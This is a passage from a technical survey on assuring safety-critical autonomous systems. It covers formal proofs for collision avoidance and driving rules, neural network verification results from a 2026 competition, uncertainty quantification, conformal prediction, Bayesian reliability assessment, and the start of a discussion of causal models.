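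The comparison was exhaustive at the grid points, but ACAS X interpolates between them in flight, and the researchers did not check the interpolated advice. They also assumed perfect knowledge of both aircraft and an intruder that flies straight. In *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X*, Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer (2021) removed the assumption of straight flight by treating the encounter as a game between two pilots. They proved that from certain regions the first pilot always has a safe manoeuvre, whatever the second does within a limit on acceleration. Some limit is necessary because no strategy can guarantee escape from a more agile aircraft.

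Jeannin and colleagues used two descriptions of the safe region. The proof was easier with one that refers to all future times, but checking billions of points required one that uses only current positions and speeds. An algorithm can in principle convert the first into the second, but they found that it would take unreasonably long, so they wrote the second by hand and proved that the two agree. *Refactoring-as-Propositions* (2026) shows how the safety proof for one of these descriptions carries over to the other. Like the earlier work, it concerns a model of ACAS X and not the software on board.

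### Duty of care as a formula

Safety on the road also depends on what other people do. A car in the middle lane of a busy motorway cannot stop other cars from swerving into it. In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) therefore aimed for a car that never causes an accident, a weaker goal than never being in one. Their model, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), comes from the driving-systems maker Mobileye. It interprets the legal duty of care, which requires people to take reasonable care when their actions could harm others.

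RSS starts from five common-sense rules: do not hit someone from behind, do not cut in recklessly, do not seize the right of way, be careful where visibility is limited, and avoid an accident if you can do so without causing another. For the first rule, the minimum gap between two cars is

v₁·t + ½a·t² + (v₁ + a·t)²/(2b₁) − v₂²/(2b₂)

or zero if this is negative. Here v₁ and v₂ are the speeds of the rear and front cars, and t is the rear car's reaction time. The rear car may accelerate at up to a during that time and then brakes at b₁ or harder, while the front car brakes at no more than b₂. With a stationary obstacle and no acceleration, the formula reduces to the rule for the crossing. If the gap becomes too small, the rear car must brake, and an argument by induction shows that it then never hits the car in front.

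Koopman, Osyk and Weast (2019), in *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World*, objected that nobody knows these quantities exactly on a real road. Grip changes from one patch to the next, brakes overheat, and sensors occasionally produce a run of bad readings. For two cars at 90 km/h, they calculated that the rear car needs a gap of about 40 metres when both brake well, but 727 metres when it is on ice and the front car has excellent grip. A car that always allowed for the worst case would be unusable. They also found that the formula misses some collisions when the rear car has the better brakes, because it compares only where the cars come to rest. The original proof assumed that b₁ is smaller than b₂, so the theorem was correct but did not cover those cases. Intel, then Mobileye's parent company, funded this study and employed one of its authors.

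The original RSS paper already contains a partial reply. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues wanted regulators to choose the values, with different ones for wet roads, ice and snow, and pointed out that human drivers also have to make reasonable assumptions about others. Koopman and colleagues proposed dividing the operating conditions into narrow segments, such as a dry, level road at a certain speed, with a separate proof for each. The car then has to make a probabilistic judgement about which segment it is in.

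This makes the formula for following distance usable, but "reasonable care" is harder to define. When a car passes a row of parked cars, a child might be behind any of them, but a rule that assumes a child is behind every one would stop traffic. Logic can't determine how much risk is acceptable, so people have to choose how slowly the car should pass, and logic can then enforce that speed.

A proof for the whole driving system is further off. Hasuo (2022) explains in *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* that the controllers contain machine learning and complicated optimisation, and that each driving scenario needs its own rule and proof. He recommends using the rules in a guard, which protects the car in the scenarios they cover even if some scenarios don't have rules yet.

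### How far proof reaches in practice

Designers can prove properties of software in service if they plan for it. For Paris's driverless Métro line 14, which opened in 1998, developers refined a formal specification of the safety software into code and proved each step. For cars, Strauss and Mitsch used a compiler that preserves the safety proof to translate their proved model into Python code, but they ran the code only in simulation.

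Learned components are different. In the 2025 revision of their report, Bloomfield and Rushby called proposals for "guaranteed safe" AI speculative. They also warned that complex systems often fail because components that each meet their requirements interact in unforeseen ways. A proof about the braking program alone would not reveal these interactions.

The largest gap concerns requirements that have no formula. "Recognise every pedestrian" would need a definition of a pedestrian in terms of pixels, and any short definition has exceptions. Platzer gives the example of a bird called Tweety. Birds fly, so Tweety should fly, but not if Tweety is a penguin, unless the penguin has a jet pack. A language model can draft a formula from an English sentence, but it cannot precisely define a concept that people themselves apply by example. Engineers can prove narrower statements about a detector,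 for instance that a slight change in brightness never alters its answer on a given image, but whether that answer is correct still depends on labels that people gave to pictures.

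## How far neural networks can be verified

Engineers accept this dependence on labelled examples because neural networks can turn images, sound and text into usable descriptions, which rules and causal diagrams cannot do on their own. Breast cancer screening provides strong evidence. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) describes a Swedish trial that randomly assigned about 106,000 women to screening with or without AI. Radiologists with AI support detected 80.5% of cancers, while pairs of radiologists without it detected 73.8%. False alarms did not increase. Specificity, the share of women without cancer who were correctly cleared, was 98.5% in both groups, according to a summary by epocrates, a medical reference service. HealthDay's *AI-Supported Mammography Screening Noninferior to Double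 Reading for Interval Cancer Rate* (2026) reports that doctors found 1.55 cancers per 1,000 women between screenings in the AI group and 1.76 in the other. This difference could be due to chance.

*AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* explains that the software sent low- and intermediate-risk mammograms to one radiologist and high-risk ones to two, and gave the radiologists advice. The trial therefore measured the software and the radiologists together. Assurance by trial suits a task in which the existing method misses a quarter of cancers and a human looks at every image. It cannot establish a failure rate of one in a billion or a limit on what the network might do with an unusual image. Verification tries to cover a whole set of inputs at once, including those that nobody has tested.

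### Small changes that alter the answer

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly to make a network give a wrong answer. Suppose the pedestrian detector's score were a weighted sum of 10,000 pixel brightnesses between 0 and 1, with every weight either 0.01 or −0.01. Changing one pixel by 1/255, the smallest step in an ordinary digital image, would move the score by about 0.00004. Changing every pixel by that amount, each in the direction that lowers the score, would reduce it by 0.39. A score of 0.7 would drop to 0.31, and a person comparing the two images would see no difference.

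Real networks are more complicated than this sum, but an attacker can apply the same idea in small steps. She works out which way to change each pixel, takes a step, pulls back any pixel that has moved too far, and repeats. This method, called projected gradient descent, is also useful to verifiers, because a single adversarial example refutes a claim of robustness. A failed search doesn't prove robustness, because it may have missed an adversarial example.

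### From input bounds to output bounds

A verifier needs a set of inputs and a condition that the outputs must meet. To verify that the detector is robust around one image x of a pedestrian, the engineers ask for a proof that

for every image x′ with |x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε at every pixel i, score(person) > score(no person)

Each pixel has its own lower and upper limit, so the permitted images form a box. Typical values of ε are 1/255 and 2/255. The verifier proves the property, finds a counterexample or runs out of time.

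A network with one input and two neurons is enough to show the main techniques:

y = relu(x) + relu(−x), with x between −1 and 1

The function relu leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into 0. Suppose the engineers want to prove that y never exceeds 1.5.

1. Interval propagation follows the lower and upper limits through the network. Since x is between −1 and 1, relu(x) is between 0 and 1, and so is relu(−x). Adding the upper limits gives y ≤ 2, which is too weak. The two neurons cannot both reach 1, because x would have to be 1 and −1 at once, but intervals do not record that both neurons depend on the same x.
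2. Linear bounds keep track of x. Over this range, relu(x) is never above the straight line (x + 1)/2, and relu(−x) is never above (1 − x)/2. When the verifier adds the two lines, x cancels out and y ≤ 1.
3. Splitting into cases makes even plain intervals exact here. If x is between 0 and 1, the second neuron outputs 0 and y = x. If x is between −1 and 0, the first neuron outputs 0 and y = −x. In both cases y ≤ 1.

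Linear bounds happen to be exact in this example. In a larger network, each bound usually leaves some slack, which can build up from layer to layer until the final bound is useless and the verifier has to split the problem into cases.

### Why case splits multiply

Once the verifier has fixed which neurons are on (with a positive input) and which are off, the network becomes a linear function that is easy to bound. But N neurons have up to 2ᴺ on/off combinations, which is about 2 × 10⁹⁰ for 300 neurons.

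Many combinations never occur. In the example, the two neurons have four possible combinations in principle, but they are never both on. Verifiers also use branch and bound. They first bound the output over the whole box, split only if the bound is too weak, and drop each part once they have proved the property for it. A small box also helps, because most neurons stay on or stay off throughout it and need no split.

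Even with these savings, verification can still be slow in the worst case. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) describes test problems that encode random SAT formulas as networks with a single hidden layer. A verifier that was fast on every network would therefore solve every such formula quickly, which no known method can do.

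### ACAS Xu

An early test of these ideas on a realistic system used ACAS Xu, the drone version of the ACAS X collision avoidance system. Its prototype used 45 small neural networks in place of a large table of scores. Each network has 300 neurons in six layers and takes five numbers describing the positions and movements of the two aircraft. The lowest of its five output scores determines the advice on whether to turn. One of the ten properties tested is that the network never advises "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is close, straight ahead and approaching.

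In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) checked the networks with an SMT solver built for ReLU. The solver lets a neuron's input and output temporarily violate the ReLU function and repairs the violations as it goes (*Conv-Reluplex*, 2026). It splits a neuron into its two cases only when it has to. Reluplex could handle networks about ten times as large as earlier methods, but individual checks took between seconds and days, and some never finished.

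In the 2026 competition, three tools settled all 186 combinations of network and property within the limit of 116 seconds each, and the fastest tools settled many in about two seconds. They proved that the property held in 139 cases and found counterexamples in the other 47, so the networks broke the stated rules in about a quarter of the cases.

### The 2026 competition

The main track of the competition had 3,373 problems on 467 networks, which ranged from about a hundred parameters to 138 million. The winner, α,β-CROWN, runs on a graphics processor and combines linear bounds with branch and bound. It solved 3,164 problems (94%), proving the property in 1,982 and finding a counterexample in 1,182. The table gives its results on six of the 24 groups of problems.

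| Networks | Property | Proved | Refuted | Unsolved | Average time limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | Advice follows safety rules | 139 | 47 | 0 | 116 seconds |
| VGG-16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters | Label stays the same when between one and all of the pixels change slightly | 18 | 0 | 0 | 20 minutes |
| A simplified object detector | At least one detection of the object remains | 66 | 0 | 6 | 5 minutes |
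| Small vision transformers | Label stays the same | 123 | 0 | 77 | 100 seconds |
| Classifiers trained to be provably robust | Label stays the same | 27 | 11 | 22 | 6 minutes |
| Traffic sign classifiers | Label stays the same | 0 | 36 | 9 | 8 minutes |

The overall figure of 94% does not estimate the chance of verifying a new network, because researchers choose the problems and, for several groups of problems, removed images that were too easy to prove. Size alone is a poor guide to difficulty. α,β-CROWN left more than a third of the vision transformer problems unsolved, although those networks have fewer than 80,000 parameters and their designers had already cut them down to two or three layers. It proved all 18 problems for VGG-16, which is over a thousand times larger.

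The traffic sign results matter most for a car. The three networks correctly classify between 82% and 96% of German road signs in ordinary tests, but that accuracy did not show how vulnerable they are to adversarial examples. The competition tested nine images with five sizes of change, making 45 cases. α,β-CROWN found adversarial examples in 36 of them and did not prove robustness in any of the other nine.

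Anyone can confirm a counterexample by running the network on it, but believing a claim that none exists requires trusting the verifier, which is itself a complicated program. Eight of the 13 tools gave at least one wrong answer or failed to supply a valid counterexample. α,β-CROWN did so once, in a group of problems with deliberately hidden counterexamples. NeuralSAT, which came fourth, did so 94 times. Vibecheck came second, solving 3,108 problems with no such errors, although its developers built it in two months with Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code.

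Such errors can be hard to spot. A tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200 vision transformer problems, compared with 123 for α,β-CROWN. But the researchers who proposed these problems had removed the images with known adversarial examples, so a false proof would rarely be caught. ACT made ten errors in other groups of problems. Rounding adds to the difficulty because many verifiers analyze a network as if it computed with exact numbers, when it actually uses rounded ones. Ladner and colleagues hope eventually to require proofs that a separate program can check.

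### Other properties, and a statistical fallback

These tools can check more than image labels. The competition also included checks on whether a drone controller is stable, whether a network's predictions for a power grid respect physical limits, and whether an estimate of an aircraft part's remaining life rises or falls as it should when the part's sensor readings change.

*NNV3* (Tumlin, Sasaki and colleagues, 2026) adds further kinds of property, including whether a network's answers stay the same when its weights change. Engineers often round the weights so that a network fits on a small chip. One test used a network that reads handwritten digits and let the weights of one layer vary by 0.2%, about the error from rounding to 8 bits. NNV3 proved that the answer would stay the same for 69 of 100 images, compared with 13 for an earlier method. It also verified 7 of 10 four-frame videos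 and could not decide the other three.

A fairness test shows how quickly proofs become harder as the box grows. NNV3 checked whether a small classifier trained on census data treats similar people alike. It could certify this for 87% of the people tested under a narrow definition of "similar", but for only 22% when the permitted differences were ten times as large.

For networks too large to verify by proof, NNV3 offers a statistical guarantee. On a small object detector, it used 9,230 sample inputs to construct a set of outputs for each property. With 99.9% confidence, at least 99.9% of new inputs from the same source produce an output in that set. Up to one input in a thousand may produce an output outside it, which is a million times the one-in-a-billion target. The guarantee no longer holds if the inputs come from a different source.

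### From a proof about a car to a property of a network

Robustness concerns the surroundings of one input. For a neural controller, the engineers would rather know that it brakes in time in every situation, however long the car drives. Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024), in *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, developed a method called VerSAILLE that obtains such a guarantee from a proof like the one for the braking program. For the car at the crossing, it would work like this:

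1. The engineers start from that proof, loosened so that the car may brake at any time but may hold its speed only if d ≥ v·t + v²/(2b).
2. From this proof, software derives a formula that states which actions are allowed at each distance and speed.
3. A network verifier searches for a state in which the car still has room to stop but the network chooses a forbidden action:

   d ≥ v²/(2b) ∧ d < v·t + v²/(2b) ∧ the network does not brake

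4. If there is no such state, the network only ever does what the proved controller was allowed to do. The original safety proof then applies to the network too, with no time limit.

The network remains free to drive smoothly or save energy whenever more than one action is safe.

Ordinary network verifiers cannot handle the term v² because they accept only linear conditions. Teuber and colleagues therefore enclose the curve between straight lines, divide the question into simpler ones, and check any counterexample against the exact formula. For a collision avoidance system, their way of dividing the question produced about 19,000 queries, while straightforward rewriting could have produced 39 trillion.

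That system consists of networks with 270 neurons each, which advise pilots to climb or descend. Teuber and colleagues used the safe regions that Jeannin and colleagues had proved for ACAS X. For an intruder in level flight, they checked eight cases, one for each piece of advice the pilot might already be following. They proved the new advice safe in two cases, which took about 20 minutes each. The other six were unsafe, and listing every region of counterexamples took between 3.7 and 5.5 hours per case. In one counterexample, the pilot is already climbing when the network advises her to descend, which leads to a near collision six seconds later. When the intruder could also climb or descend, Teuber and colleagues found counterexamples even in the two cases that had been safe.

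They also trained a network to steer a simulated Zeppelin in wind. It performed very well in tests, but verification showed that it was unsafe in large parts of its input space, because certain unlikely gusts could defeat it. Random testing seldom produces those gusts.

A small network that passed such a check could serve as the simple channel B in Littlewood and Rushby's bound. Its probability of imperfection would depend on whether the physical model, the specification and the verifier were correct. The main obstacle is scale. Teuber and colleagues note that robustness verifiers sometimes handle networks with hundreds of thousands of neurons, but only over a tiny part of the input space. The largest network they had verified over a whole input space had 270 neurons.

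### Large models

The largest network in the competition, VGG-16, has 138 million parameters, while large language models have hundreds of billions or more. NNV3 does not yet support attention, a mechanism central to these models. Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* that applying formal verification directly to large general-purpose models poses severe problems of scale and specification. They recommend focusing proofs on the smaller components and interfaces around such a model, and linking every proved property to a requirement of the whole system.

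Even unlimited computing power would not solve the second problem. Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems*, observe that failures of learned models are so easy to find that no one can argue such a model is perfect. A more powerful verifier would mostly find those failures sooner.

### Robust is different from right

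A detector that outputs "no person" for every image is perfectly robust but never detects anyone, so researchers report certified accuracy, the share of test images on which a network is both correct and provably robust. One network in the competition correctly classified 83.5% of images from a standard collection, but its certified accuracy for changes of up to 2/255 was only 66.0%. A network of the same design, trained to withstand changes of up to 8/255, had a lower ordinary accuracy of 57.2% and a certified accuracy of 35.5%.

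When the car meets a new scene, nobody has labelled the image, so a verifier could at most show that the detector would give the same answer for slightly different images. If the detector has missed a person in dark clothing, it may miss her in all of those images too.

The engineers want the detector to recognise every pedestrian, but this requirement cannot be expressed as a box, meaning a range of allowed values for each pixel. Two photographs of people on a crossing at dusk can differ greatly in thousands of pixels. A box wide enough to contain both would also contain images of an empty crossing, for which "person" is the wrong answer.

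Engineers can describe more realistic variation by placing a second network, an image generator, in front of the one under test. In one group of competition problems, the generator produces a camera view of a vehicle from five numbers, one setting the distance to the vehicle and four controlling the surroundings. The network under test estimates the distance from the image. A range for each of these five numbers defines a varied set of plausible images, and the verifier can treat the two networks as one. α,β-CROWN proved 8 of the 21 properties and refuted 12. The proofs cover only images that the generator can produce, and engineers have no proof that it can produce everything a camera will see.

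## How probability measures uncertainty and reliability

No proof covers everything a camera will see, so the car has to act on detector reports that are sometimes wrong. While it drives, its software can use probability to calculate how likely it is that someone is at the crossing, given the detector's report. Before the car goes into service, an assessor can use probability to calculate how confident she should be that it will rarely fail. Both calculations use Bayes' rule, but they need different evidence.

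### What an alarm means

Suppose someone is at the crossing on 1% of approaches. The detector raises an alarm 99% of the time when a person is there, and 2% of the time when nobody is. In 10,000 approaches, a person is present on 100, and the detector raises an alarm on 99 of them. It also raises 198 false alarms on the other 9,900. Only 99 of the 297 alarms are real:

P(person | alarm) = (0.01 × 0.99) / (0.01 × 0.99 + 0.99 × 0.02) = 1/3

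The detector raises no alarm on the remaining 9,703 approaches, but on one of them it has missed a person. When there is no alarm, the chance that someone is there is therefore about one in 10,000.

Whether a one-in-three chance justifies braking depends on the costs. If hitting a person is 1,000 times as bad as braking for nobody, the car should brake whenever the probability is above about one in 1,000. The answer also depends on how busy the crossing is, even if the detector works equally well everywhere:

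| Crossing | Chance of a person beforehand | After an alarm | After no alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet road at night | 0.01% | 0.5% | 1 in 980,000 |
| The running example | 1% | 33% | 1 in 9,700 |
| Outside a school as lessons end | 20% | 93% | 1 in 390 |

Outside the school, the risk is still above one in 1,000 when the detector reports nobody, so the car should slow down anyway.

A camera takes many images a second, but how much a second frame in which the detector finds no one lowers the risk depends on whether the detector's errors in the two frames are independent. If they are, the chance that someone is there falls from one in 10,000 to about one in a million. But if glare hid the person in the first frame and is still there in the second, the detector would miss her again, and the chance hardly changes. Even if only a tenth of all misses have a lasting cause like this, the chance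 after two such frames is about one in 87,000, eleven times as high as it would be if the errors were independent.

### Uncertainty about a single image

The figures of 99% and 2% are averages over many test images. For a single image, engineers want the network's score to show how uncertain the answer is. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (Gillis and Trappenberg, 2026) distinguishes two sources of uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise in the data, such as a blurred shape that could be a person or a post. Epistemic uncertainty comes from not knowing the right model, and more training data can reduce it. The boundary depends partly on the model, because a better sensor might turn noise into something the network can learn.

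Ordinary training settles on one set of weights. A Bayesian neural network instead uses a probability distribution over possible weights, updates it on the training data D, and averages the predictions:

p(y | x, D) = ∫ p(y | x, w) p(w | D) dw

Here x is the image, y the answer and w the weights. Nobody can calculate this exactly for a large network, so engineers approximate it. In one method, they fit a bell-shaped distribution to each weight. In another, called Monte Carlo dropout, they run the same image through the network many times, switching off different neurons at random, and measure how much the answers vary.

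A deep ensemble is a simpler method in which engineers train several networks, often five, from different random starting weights and average their scores. If all five give an image a score of 0.5 for "person", their agreement suggests that the image itself is ambiguous. If they give 0.95, 0.9, 0.5, 0.1 and 0.05, the average is still 0.5, but their disagreement suggests that the training data was not enough to determine the answer.

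Gillis and Trappenberg report that ensembles usually do better than approximate Bayesian networks. A likely reason is that common approximations consider only solutions close to a single one, while networks with different starting weights reach quite different solutions. However, five networks take five times as much computation to train and run as one, and networks that share most of their weights to reduce this computation tend to give nearly identical answers. Even separate networks can make the same mistakes, so their agreement does not prove that they are right.

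### Checking the scores

A detector is well calibrated if a person is present in 70% of the images to which it gives a score of 0.7, and likewise for every other score. The usual measure of miscalibration is the expected calibration error. To compute it, engineers group the predictions by confidence, compare the average confidence in each group with the share of correct answers, and average the gaps, weighted by group size. Suppose a network is 95% confident on 800 images and right on 90% of them, and 70% confident on another 200 and right on half. Its calibration error is 0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.08.

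A detector can have a low calibration error without being useful. One that reported a 1% chance of a person on every approach to the crossing would be perfectly calibrated but would never distinguish a person from an empty road. The Brier score reflects this weakness. It is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 or 0), so lower is better. The constant detector scores 0.0099, while the detector in the example scores 0.0067 if it reports the probabilities from Bayes' rule.

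Temperature scaling is a simple way to correct overconfident scores. Engineers divide the network's raw outputs by a single number, chosen using data held back from training. This makes the scores less extreme without changing the ranking of the answers.

These repairs work well on data like those used for the adjustment. In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) tested methods under distribution shift. They distorted test images in 16 ways, such as blurring, at five strengths each. Accuracy and calibration both worsened with every method as the distortion grew. Ensembles did best in most of their tests, and five networks were enough to get most of the benefit. Temperature scaling worked on the original test images but much less well on strongly distorted ones. On shifted advertising data, it gave worse Brier scores than no adjustment.

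Newer networks are often better calibrated from the start, but shift is still a problem. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) describes tests on models that classify satellite images. Under heavy cloud, one model's calibration error was 0.400 before temperature scaling and 0.403 after. Temperature scaling failed because the engineers had chosen its one number using clear images. Ensembles helped only partly. A Gaussian process, a statistical model whose uncertainty grows with distance from its training data, roughly halved the overconfidence when used as the final layer.

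### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction turns any model's output into a range with a guaranteed error rate, without assuming that the model's own scores are right. Suppose the car's software estimates the distance to a person, and the braking program needs an estimate that rarely exceeds the true distance.

1. The engineers collect n calibration cases that played no part in training, and measure the true distance in each.
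2. They give each case a score, the estimated distance minus the true one. A high score means that the estimate was dangerously long.
3. They choose an acceptable error rate α, sort the scores, and take the ⌈(n+1)(1−α)⌉-th smallest, where the brackets mean rounding up. Call this value q.
4. For each new image, the software reports that the person is at least (estimate − q) away.

With 99 cases and an error rate of 5%, q is the 95th smallest score. If that score is 1.8 metres, an estimate of 15 metres becomes "at least 13.2 metres", and the braking program can use the shorter distance. Zheng and colleagues cite work that includes such bounds in the interface between perception and reasoning.

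The guarantee follows from counting ranks. If the new case is exchangeable with the n calibration cases, meaning that all orderings of the n + 1 cases are equally likely, its score is equally likely to take any of the n + 1 ranks (leaving ties aside). The chance that it is no higher than the k-th smallest calibration score is therefore k/(n+1), which is at least 1 − α when k = ⌈(n+1)(1−α)⌉.

The same counting shows how much data the method needs. The rank k cannot be larger than n, because there are only n scores to choose from. So

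(n+1)(1−α) ≤ n, which means n ≥ 1/α − 1

Conformal prediction needs at least 19 labelled cases for an error rate of 5%, and at least 999 for 0.1%. With fewer cases, the method can guarantee only an unlimited range. An error rate of 10⁻⁹ would need 999,999,999 cases, and q would then be the largest error among them. Conformal prediction alone therefore cannot support a claim of such a low error rate, for much the same reason that testing alone cannot.

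Exchangeability is also harder to achieve than it looks. A thousand frames from ten drives are closer to ten independent cases than to a thousand, because frames from one drive share the same light, road and weather. Engineers should therefore put all the frames from a drive in either the training data or the calibration data, not both.

The guarantee is also only an average over all situations. If 90% of approaches are by day, with a correct bound 99% of the time, and 10% are at night, with a correct bound only 59% of the time, the bound is correct 95% of the time overall. Engineers can calibrate day and night separately, but each condition then needs its own cases, and they can always divide conditions further, such as by rain, glare or dark clothing. *CUBICS* (2026) treats reliability similarly, with a separate failure probability for each kind of situation. No method can guarantee coverage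 for every individual input from a finite sample.

*Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* (Lawal, Pasbanigoloojeh and Bilbis, 2026) compared 12 methods on seven sets of engineering data. The target was 95% coverage, meaning that a method's ranges should contain the true value 95% of the time. On new cases from the same source as the training data, the conformal methods achieved at least 94.6% coverage on every set. The hardest tests used conditions missing from the training data, such as concrete older than any specimen, a new kind of engine fault, and an air-quality sensor's first winter. On these tests, the average coverage of the 11 methods that always gave a finite range was between 40% and 75%, and no method was consistently better than the others. Some Gaussian-process ranges contained every true value, but only because they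 were twice as wide as the whole spread of the data.

The twelfth method, weighted conformal prediction, gives more weight to calibration cases that resemble the new conditions. When too few calibration cases were similar, it returned an unlimited range, which happened for 85% of the cases in the hardest tests. A car's software can treat an unlimited range as a signal to slow down. But the method cannot detect every change. If a sensor ages so that the same reading now corresponds to a different distance, the new readings may look just like the old ones, and the method will still give a finite range.

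### Prior confidence and failure-free testing

Ranges of this kind describe single predictions, but an assessor wants to know how often the whole system will fail. Even a perfect test record can leave that rate uncertain. Suppose a learned controller lands a spacecraft safely in all 100 trials. If every success rate was equally plausible beforehand, the probability that the true rate is at least 99% is only 64%. *Bayesian Deployment Approval for Learned Landing Controllers under Finite Rollout Validation* (2026) likewise found that near-perfect landing results may not be enough for approval.

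An assessor who has other evidence can do better. In *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions*, Strigini and Povyakalo (2013) show how to combine it with testing, using conservative Bayesian inference. Let P be the assessor's prior probability that the software has no dangerous faults. If it does have faults, let q be the probability that it fails on a demand. After n demands without a failure, the probability that it also handles the next m without one is

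R = [P + (1−P)(1−q)ⁿ⁺ᵐ] / [P + (1−P)(1−q)ⁿ]

Nobody knows q, so the assessor uses the value that makes R smallest. That value lies between the extremes, because software with q close to 1 would almost certainly have failed already, and software with q close to 0 would rarely fail in future. For 1,000 past and 1,000 future demands, with P = 0.5, the worst-case q is about one failure in 1,100 demands, and R is 83%. With P = 0.9, R is at least 97%. Strigini and Povyakalo proved that no belief about q, however complicated, gives a lower R for the same P.

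Choosing the worst case keeps an assessor's confidence from growing too fast, as it would if she knew nothing about q and treated all values from 0 to 1 as equally likely. That assumption might look pessimistic because it implies an average failure rate of 50%, but a few successes are enough to rule out most of the high values.

Bloomfield and Rushby give a rule of thumb for the benefit of prior confidence. Without other evidence, n hours free of failure give about an even chance of another n. With 95% prior confidence that there are no faults, the same n hours support a claim about the next 10n hours, for which the formula gives at least a 96% chance of no failure. Most of this comes from the prior, since software with a 95% chance of being fault-free has at least a 95% chance of surviving any period. Testing mainly limits the risk in the remaining 5% of cases, where the software has faults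 that could otherwise cause a failure almost immediately.

This allows a gradual introduction. If a new aircraft system will fly 100,000 hours in its first year, 10,000 hours of testing may be enough to begin. The first year's record then supports a larger fleet in the second year. The estimated risk is highest for the earliest passengers, so it has to be acceptable from the start.

An assessor must support the prior with evidence, such as formal proofs, thorough inspections, and earlier products that the same organisation built in the same way. She can never be certain that those products had no faults, only that years of use and scrutiny revealed none. Strigini and Povyakalo therefore also allow a prior belief that failures are extremely rare rather than impossible. They consider it a strength that a single failure disproves a claim that a product has no faults, because engineers would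 normally withdraw such a product and look for the fault.

### Priors for learned systems

Given Bloomfield and Rushby's objection to learned components, an assessor would have no evidence for assigning a pedestrian detector a high probability (P) of being free of faults. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) also rules out the possibility that the software of self-driving cars is free of faults.

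Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, replaced the belief that the car has no faults with a weaker one, that it meets an engineering goal. In their example, the goal is a death rate one-hundredth of the human rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles. An assessor who is 90% confident before testing that the car meets the goal needs 69 million miles without a death to be 95% confident that it is at least as safe as human drivers. That is about a quarter of the 275 million miles RAND calculated without using a prior. If her prior confidence is only 10%, she needs 476 million miles, so the method does not always reduce testing.

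The 90% figure is the weak point. Zhao and colleagues suggest that it could be supported partly by simpler safety systems that back up the learned software and that engineers can verify by conventional means. This is reasonable for hazards that those systems can handle without relying on the same detector.

Formal procedures for questioning experts can make a prior more transparent. In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) recommend checking whether the conclusion changes when the prior does. They also cite measurements that have repeatedly found errors in even the best pedestrian detectors. Such measurements are good evidence that the error rate is above some minimum, but they do not show that it is below a very small maximum. For a learned detector, a claim of one miss in 1,000 or 10,000 demands is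 therefore more defensible than a claim of a much lower rate, because engineers can test it directly and the prior matters less.

A death also adds far more to the required mileage under conservative assumptions. After one death, the formula that gave 69 million miles gives about 1.6 billion, while an ordinary calculation without a prior gives about 430 million. The conservative figure is so high because the assessor has to allow for the possibility that a car meeting the goal would almost never cause a death. In that case, even one death is strong evidence that this car does not meet the goal.

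Salako and Muhammad found an even larger effect when the assessor knows what kind of failure occurred. They considered a safety monitor that can miss a danger or raise a false alarm. If the assessor has evidence only about the monitor's total error rate, she cannot rule out that a sufficiently reliable monitor would never raise a false alarm. One false alarm then reduces her confidence to zero, and no later success can restore it. If she has evidence that both kinds of error have some minimum rate, her confidence can recover, but in one example this takes about 10 trillion further correct decisions. That is a thousand times as many as when she ignores the kind of failure, so ignoring it would have made the assessment dangerously optimistic.

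Software updates and new cities weaken the evidence again. Suppose a car has driven the 69 million miles and the company then updates its software. Zhao and colleagues calculate that the new version needs another 19 million miles without a death if the assessor is 99% sure it is no worse than the old one. If she is only 80% sure, it needs about 170 million, more than the original version needed. In an example from *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026), 1,000 failure-free scenarios in the old conditions count for only about 120 in the new ones.

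Most of these calculations also treat each mile or decision as an independent trial. Salako and Muhammad found that when an assessor doubts this, failure-free operation raises her confidence at first, but after a very long run her confidence falls, eventually approaching zero. Such a run could mean that the monitor is reliable or that easy conditions have persisted, just as two silent frames could mean an empty crossing or lasting glare.

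## How causal models predict the effect of interventions

A probability model fitted to the car's logs would capture the runs of misses that lasting glare causes. But it could not predict how many dangerous encounters would remain if the engineers made the car slow down in glare, because the logs were recorded before that change. To predict the effect of a change, engineers also need to know which variables influence which.

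### Seeing and setting

Suppose the car has a slow mode for approaching crossings, which its software usually switches on in glare. The table shows the number of near misses with pedestrians across 10,000 approaches.

| Conditions | Slow mode | Approaches | Near misses | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glare | On | 1,800 | 72 | 4% |
| Glare | Off | 200 | 16 | 8% |
| No glare | On | 800 | 4 | 0.5% |
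| No glare | Off | 7,200 | 72 | 1% |

Slow mode halves the rate of near misses both with and without glare. Overall, however, near misses occurred on 2.9% of approaches with slow mode on (76 of 2,600) and on 1.2% with it off (88 of 7,400), because slow mode is mostly on in glare, which itself makes near misses more likely. An engineer who saw only these totals might remove slow mode.

A causal graph makes this explicit. It has an arrow from each variable to every variable it directly influences, and no loops. Here the arrows run from glare to slow mode, from glare to near misses, and from slow mode to near misses. Glare is a confounder, a common cause of the two variables the engineer is comparing. Structural equations add how each variable depends on its direct causes and on a noise term U, which stands for everything the graph leaves out:

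glare = U₁
slow mode = f(glare, U₂)
near miss = g(glare, slow mode, U₃)

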